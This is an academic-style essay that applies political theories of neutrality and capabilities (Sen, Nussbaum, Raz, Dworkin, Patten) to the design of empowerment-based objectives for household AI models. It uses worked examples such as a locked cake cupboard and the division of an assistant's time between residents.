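Ben eats fruit whether or not the cupboard is open, but when it is open he also has to resist the cake. In Kreps's model, adding an option can never make a menu worse, so the model cannot represent Ben's difficulty. An assistant that maximises his bits will open the cupboard. Opening it is worse than steering someone away from a goal inside a tunnel, because Ben wants to lose the option, whereas the other person would lose options only as a side effect of reaching the goal.

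The designer could count locking the cupboard for the evening as an option. At seven o'clock, Ben could then lock it, leave it open and eat cake, or leave it open and not eat cake. That gives him three options instead of two, or 1.58 bits instead of 1. But once he has locked it he has 0 bits, and an assistant that recalculates his score can raise it by 1 bit by unlocking the cupboard. If the assistant will always do that, Ben never had the option of locking it for the evening. To give him that option, the assistant has to let his decision stand even when reversing it would raise his score.

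People can also gain from limiting their own options when they deal with others, as Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A robber has less reason to threaten a shop assistant who cannot open the safe. A robot that taught the assistant the combination would give her more options but put her in danger.

Honouring every request of this kind would be a mistake too, because Ben might feel faint at nine o'clock and need sugar, or he might have changed his mind for good reasons. Keeping the cupboard locked favours what Ben wanted at seven o'clock over what he wants at nine, and opening it does the reverse. Always keeping options open therefore favours people who want to go on choosing over people who want to commit themselves, without any information about which kind Ben is.

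### What people can do with the same goods

Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, criticised primary goods for a different reason, which is that people can do very different things with the same goods. He imagined a disabled man who gets half as much welfare as someone else from the same income. A utilitarian, who maximises total welfare, may give the disabled man less money because the other person would gain more welfare from it. If welfare rises with the square root of income, for example, the utilitarian would give him 20 of 100 units of income and the other person 80. His welfare would then be a quarter of the other person's, compared with half under an equal division.

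Rawls's principle compares people by their primary goods, so a man's disability doesn't affect how much it gives him. A rule that equalises welfare would give him more, but only if he is unhappy. Sen pointed out that he might be cheerful by nature or expect a reward in the afterlife. The welfare rule would then give him nothing extra, although he still couldn't get around.

Sen concluded that what matters is whether people can do certain basic things, such as move about, feed themselves adequately and take part in the life of their community. He called these abilities basic capabilities and accused Rawls of "fetishism" for valuing goods instead of what goods do for people. Needs also vary with health, climate, working conditions and body size, so the problem extends beyond severe disability. In *Freer than others*, published in the London Review of Books, Bernard Williams replied that freedom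 is itself one of Rawls's primary goods, so Sen could hardly dismiss all of them as mere means to freedom. Sen's objection still applies to income and wealth.

Option-based objectives avoid some of this criticism because they measure what a person can do, so a cheerful temperament doesn't lower the person's claim to help. But they usually measure this by the actions a person can take, which puts people with limited movement at a disadvantage even when the assistant's model of them is accurate.

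Suppose Ana can step in any of four directions or stay where she is, while Cleo is paralysed and controls a single switch, which she can press or leave alone. A person's empowerment can't exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences available to them. Over three steps, Ana has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 sequences, so she can have up to 6.97 bits. Cleo has eight, so she can have at most 3 bits, whatever the assistant does for her. If each of her sequences produces a different pattern of coloured lights, she already has all 3. An assistant that maximises total empowerment then gains nothing by connecting the switch to her door or a call bell instead.

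A longer horizon would reduce the difference between Ana and Cleo. Suppose the house allows 32 outcomes, and people use a device to select one through a sequence of actions. Ana needs three steps to select any outcome and Cleo needs five, so over five steps each can select any of the 32, which gives them both 5 bits. With a three-step horizon, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, Cleo's slowness would count as a lack of control.

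Better equipment would help too. A screen that tracks Cleo's eyes and offers 16 commands could give her 4 bits per step. But the usual model of assistance fixes each person's list of actions in advance. An assistant built on that model can change what Cleo's switch does, but replacing the switch would not raise its score.

Even with these changes, an assistant that adds up bits would neglect Cleo if helping her took longer than helping Ana, as the utilitarian does in Sen's example. Giving priority to whoever has least would not distinguish control of coloured lights from control of the door.

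### Lists of capabilities

Sen did not say how much weight each basic capability should have, and he thought the weights would depend on the society. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum went further and proposed a list of ten central capabilities:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, which includes moving freely from place to place
- using the senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, or planning one's own life
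- affiliation with other people
- living with concern for other species
- play
- control over one's political and material surroundings

Nussbaum argued that a just society brings everyone up to a threshold on each of the ten capabilities, and that plenty of one does not make up for too little of another. An assistant using such a list would not count Cleo's coloured lights as enough, because they do not help her leave the building. It would also have no reason to shut someone out of every room to free a board of useless switches.

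Nussbaum's list is useful because it is not neutral. She chose to include play and concern for other species but not, for example, obedience to God. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* notes that her theory began from Aristotle's account of human flourishing, which is a conception of the good.

Nussbaum replied that the list protects abilities without requiring anyone to use them, so a person with enough food is free to fast. She added that its items are general enough for each society to interpret in its own way, and that people of different religions can accept them for political purposes without agreeing on why they matter. These replies work well for a person who fasts alone, but less well for a community whose way of life depends on some members lacking these abilities, such as one in which women cannot own property. Many people would be glad to see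 such a community lose out, but for reasons other than neutrality.

In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen asked whether the capability approach needs a complete list of capabilities. He preferred to let people decide through public discussion which capabilities matter in a given place. This gives more people a say, but a majority can still overlook what matters to a few.

Alex John London and Hoda Heidari applied the capability approach to AI in *Beneficent Intelligence* (2024). In their framework, a system meaningfully benefits someone if it improves their ability to advance their life plans and well-being while respecting their fundamental rights. They contrasted this with ways a system can wrong people, including unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination. The framework covers everyone affected by the system, so a user's gains do not cancel a bystander's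 claims. But an assistant can't tell whether it is advancing Ben's life plans without knowing something about them. An assistant following the framework would probably keep the cake cupboard locked, but to do so it would have to stop ignoring Ben's goals.

### Helping and hindering equally

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz worked out what neutrality, taken literally, would require. Iwasa (2010) explains in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* that Raz's main definition has three parts. People are neutral between two parties if they can affect both, help or hinder both equally, and do so because the effect is equal. Raz called equal help without that reason "by-product" neutrality. An assistant that helped Ana and Ben equally only because they both lived near the front door would be neutral in this weaker sense, but only until one of them moved to the attic.

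Neutrality in Raz's sense can be unfair. Raz uses Alan Montefiore's example of a father whose two children are quarrelling and both want his support. The older, stronger child wins whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. The father is neutral either way, but the younger child has good reason to complain.

What counts as helping can also be unclear. Raz considered a war between Ethiopia and Somalia in which Uruguay had no trade with either side. Suppose Uruguay could supply something that one side lacked and the other had plenty of. If failing to help counts as hindering, Uruguay must supply the side that lacks it to be neutral. But on the ordinary understanding of neutrality, Uruguay would stop being neutral if it started supplying one side during the war.

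Wojciech Sadurski thought the parties' reasonable expectations could settle such cases. Neither country went to war expecting supplies from Uruguay, so Uruguay hinders neither by staying out. Iwasa answered that reasonable people can expect different things in the same circumstances. Expectations also depend on past treatment. If an assistant has opened the garden gate every morning for Ana but never for Ben, only Ana will expect the help, so withholding it will count as hindering only her. Using expectations as the baseline would therefore be a form of status quo neutrality.

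Iwasa read Raz as showing that even approximate neutrality is unattainable, because different baselines give conflicting answers and there is no rational ground for choosing among them. Fisher and colleagues' more hopeful view, that neutrality comes in degrees, makes sense only after someone has chosen a baseline. An assistant's help to Ana and Ben can become more equal when measured against yesterday while becoming less equal when measured against an empty house.

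Raz also distinguished narrow from comprehensive neutrality. A country that keeps selling food to one side in a war but refuses to sell weapons to either is narrowly neutral. It withholds only what the two sides want because of the war. Comprehensive neutrality covers everything that could affect the outcome, including food. Raz argued that narrow neutrality is useless to a state, because citizens' disagreement about how to live involves almost everything they do. Sadurski replied that many conflicts are more limited, such as a dispute about banning obscene books, which mostly concerns books.

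Sadurski's reply is useful for an assistant with a limited job. If Ana and Ben both want the spare room, a cleaning robot can keep washing their dishes without helping either of them claim it. An assistant that runs the whole house affects much more of their lives, so Raz's argument applies to it more directly.

Iwasa's own argument against neutrality uses a numerical example. Suppose one citizen wants −4 units of something and another wants 6. The state can provide 1 unit, which is 5 away from each. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, that amount favours the third, and no amount is equally far from all three. Providing 1,000 units is nearly neutral, since the distances are 1,004, 994 and 999, but nobody wants that much. The example shows that equality of outcome is worth little if everyone ends up badly off. It doesn't show that neutrality in general is almost impossible, because it covers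 only neutrality that requires people to end up equally close to what they want. A state could instead give all citizens the same means and let them use those means as they like.

### Enough worthwhile options

Raz was a liberal who rejected state neutrality. He accepted perfectionism, the view that the state should help people to live good lives. His former student Steven Wall describes this combination in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*. Raz valued autonomy, and he argued that autonomous people need an adequate range of worthwhile options rather than as many options as possible.

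One of Raz's examples is a man who has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there with enough food. He can decide whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear, but nothing he decides matters much. If he has eight such options at any moment, his score is 3 bits, the same as someone choosing among eight careers. Another is a woman alone on an island with a fierce animal that hunts her. All her decisions are important, but she can never think about anything except survival. Raz thought neither was autonomous.

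An objective based on Raz's view would bring everyone up to an adequate range of options and then stop, like a count of rooms that ignores any beyond the third. It would reduce the harm to people like the choir's singers, since someone who already has enough options does not need a car just to add another option.

Somebody would still have to decide which options are worthwhile and how many are enough. Patten argued that the need for an adequate range of options gives the state less reason to favour particular ways of life than Raz supposed, because most liberal societies already offer thousands. The more common injustice is that some groups cannot use them. Raz himself later wrote that many societies bar foreigners, poor people and others from existing options. Opening those options to everyone does not require judging which are best. In a house, this would mean letting Ben into the rooms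 that Ana already uses.

Perfectionists can accept some neutrality too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wall proposed in 2010 that the state should be neutral only among ideals that reason cannot rank as better or worse. A state following this principle could not favor music over gardening, but it could discourage a way of life that it had good grounds to think worthless. The principle is reasonable if the state judges well. At home, though, most people would object to a robot that hid their lottery tickets, even if its judgement about lotteries was sound.

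### Equal respect, equal reasons and equal treatment

Ronald Dworkin appealed to equality to defend the view that governments should "be neutral on the question of the good life", a phrase quoted in *Justice and human good* (Doppelt and Arneson, 2002). He argued that a government fails to treat citizens as equals if it prefers one conception of the good because officials think it better or because more people hold it. In The New York Review of Books in 1983, he compared a liberalism based on neutrality with one based on equality and preferred the second.

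Critics reply that respecting people does not require respecting all their opinions. They argue that a state that favours a sound ideal and explains its reasons treats citizens as capable of changing their minds. Nussbaum answered that some beliefs are so central to a person's search for meaning that official disapproval of them marks the person as less worthy. Her answer is strong for religious beliefs but weak for preferences such as taste in furniture.

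Dworkin also suggested how a neutral institution could distribute things. He imagined people on an island bidding for everything there with equal numbers of clamshells, until nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. The more other people want the things someone's plans require, the less that person can buy. An assistant could similarly give Ana and Ben equal budgets of its time and let them spend these as they wished. It would not have to guess their goals or compare their bits. Equal budgets would still be worth less to Cleo, and Dworkin proposed to compensate disabled people by the amount of insurance that people would have bought had they not known their own risk of disability, but setting that amount requires guessing what people would have chosen.

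In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, Will Kymlicka (1989) defended neutral states against the charge that they favour individualistic lives. He distinguished three versions of the charge and argued that each misreads liberal theory. He took neutrality to concern the reasons for a policy, not its consequences, so the state must not justify what it does by ranking ways of life. Communal ways of life also need resources, as a monastery needs land and a building, and people who want such a life can pool theirs. Kymlicka also thought that ways of life should gain or lose members through persuasion, without the state's help, partly because official support would tend to go to groups that are already good at getting it.

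Pooling helps a group that wants something it can buy. But each of the singers needs the other eleven, and money can't guarantee that. Kymlicka accepted that critics of liberalism had raised important questions about the relationship between the state, society and culture, which both sides had neglected.

Patten thought neutrality should be judged by what the state puts in, rather than by its reasons or the effects of its policies. He called this neutrality of treatment. A state can establish a church for neutral reasons, so neutral reasons are not enough. Almost every policy, including freedom of speech, has unequal effects, so a ban on unequal effects would rule out nearly everything. Neutrality of treatment is like a philanthropist giving two projects equal amounts of money, rather than dividing the money so that they succeed equally.

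In Patten's main example, a council opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball and only a few want cricket, so the softball players get their games and the cricketers never find enough players. The council has still treated both sports alike. Taxing cricket bats at 25 percent and softball bats at 15 percent would treat them unequally, even if the tax stopped nobody from playing.

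Patten based this on fairness. If a council spends general taxes on an expensive lacrosse stadium and builds nothing comparable for anyone else, it takes resources that other people could have used for their own goals. He allowed that a state might sometimes have stronger reasons to depart from neutrality. He also accepted that his argument will not convince people who think fairness requires equal success. The cricketers, for example, might say that a field they can't use is no help. Sen's objection is harder to answer, because a player who uses a wheelchair has the same permission as others to use the field but did not choose to need a different surface.

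Richard Arneson's *Liberal neutrality on the good: An autopsy* (2003) rejects the principle altogether. Arneson accepted that its defenders see it as an extension of religious tolerance, but argued that they apply a double standard. They keep ideals of the good life out of politics because reasonable people disagree about them, yet reasonable people also disagree about justice, and every state acts on some view of it. Arneson also imagined a state that uses a windfall to subsidise opera at no cost to taxpayers. If opera really is valuable, it is hard to see what is wrong with this.

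Patten replied that even a free subsidy might harm people who love musicals, because some of the audience would switch to opera and tickets for musicals could become more expensive. He accepted that a small subsidy might still be justified, especially if opera would otherwise disappear. As for the double standard, a state can't avoid acting on some view of justice, but it can avoid promoting particular ways of life. An assistant's designer similarly can't avoid choosing an aggregation rule. Avoiding judgements about ways of life is harder for the designer than for the state, because even recording the positions of objects favours some activities over others.

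### Which of these an assistant could satisfy

Neutrality of aim is the easiest kind for a designer to achieve. A designer who has a robot record the positions of objects only so that it can get around doesn't intend to favour gardeners over people who pray. But outsiders can't easily check the designer's intentions, and a neutral aim doesn't help people whose activities the robot fails to record.

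Neutrality of justification is harder. Ben with his cupboard and the singers with their choir can both reasonably reject the claim that more options are better, even though it seems to rank no way of life above another. *Neutrality, Political* points out that whether neutrality should concern reasons or effects depends on the deeper values behind it. Patten responded by admitting that the case for neutrality rests on a value that is not neutral, that everyone should have a fair chance to pursue the goals they actually have. That value gives a designer reason both to give people options and to leave Ben's cupboard locked.

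An assistant could satisfy neutrality of treatment, but not by maximising a total. Suppose it has two hours to clear blocked doorways. It needs ten minutes to open another room to Ana and thirty to open one to Ben, who needs a ramp.

| Rule | Time for Ana | Time for Ben | Rooms Ana gains | Rooms Ben gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most rooms in total | 120 minutes | none | 12 | 0 |
| Equal time | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 6 | 2 |
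| Equal gains | 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 3 | 3 |

All three rules satisfy anonymity, but only equal time is neutral treatment in Patten's sense, and that depends on what the designer measures. The result could be different if the assistant divided its timber equally instead of its time.

The last rule gives equal gains in rooms, but this is still not neutrality of effect as Rawls and Patten used the term, which concerns how well people's conceptions of the good do. If Ana wants a studio and none of her three new rooms has enough light for one, while Ben wants a kitchen and gets it, equal gains in rooms have had very unequal effects on their lives. An assistant that does not know what they want can't measure this difference, so it can't aim to remove it.

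Patten described three ways for a state to treat conceptions of the good alike, and two of them need no information about anyone's goals. An assistant could apply the same general rules to everyone, such as never locking a door against anyone. It could also provide things that nearly everybody uses, such as clear corridors and working lights. The third is to give different people different things of comparable worth, as a council does when it builds a skating rink for some residents and squash courts for others. To do that for Ana and Ben, the assistant would have to ask them what they want.
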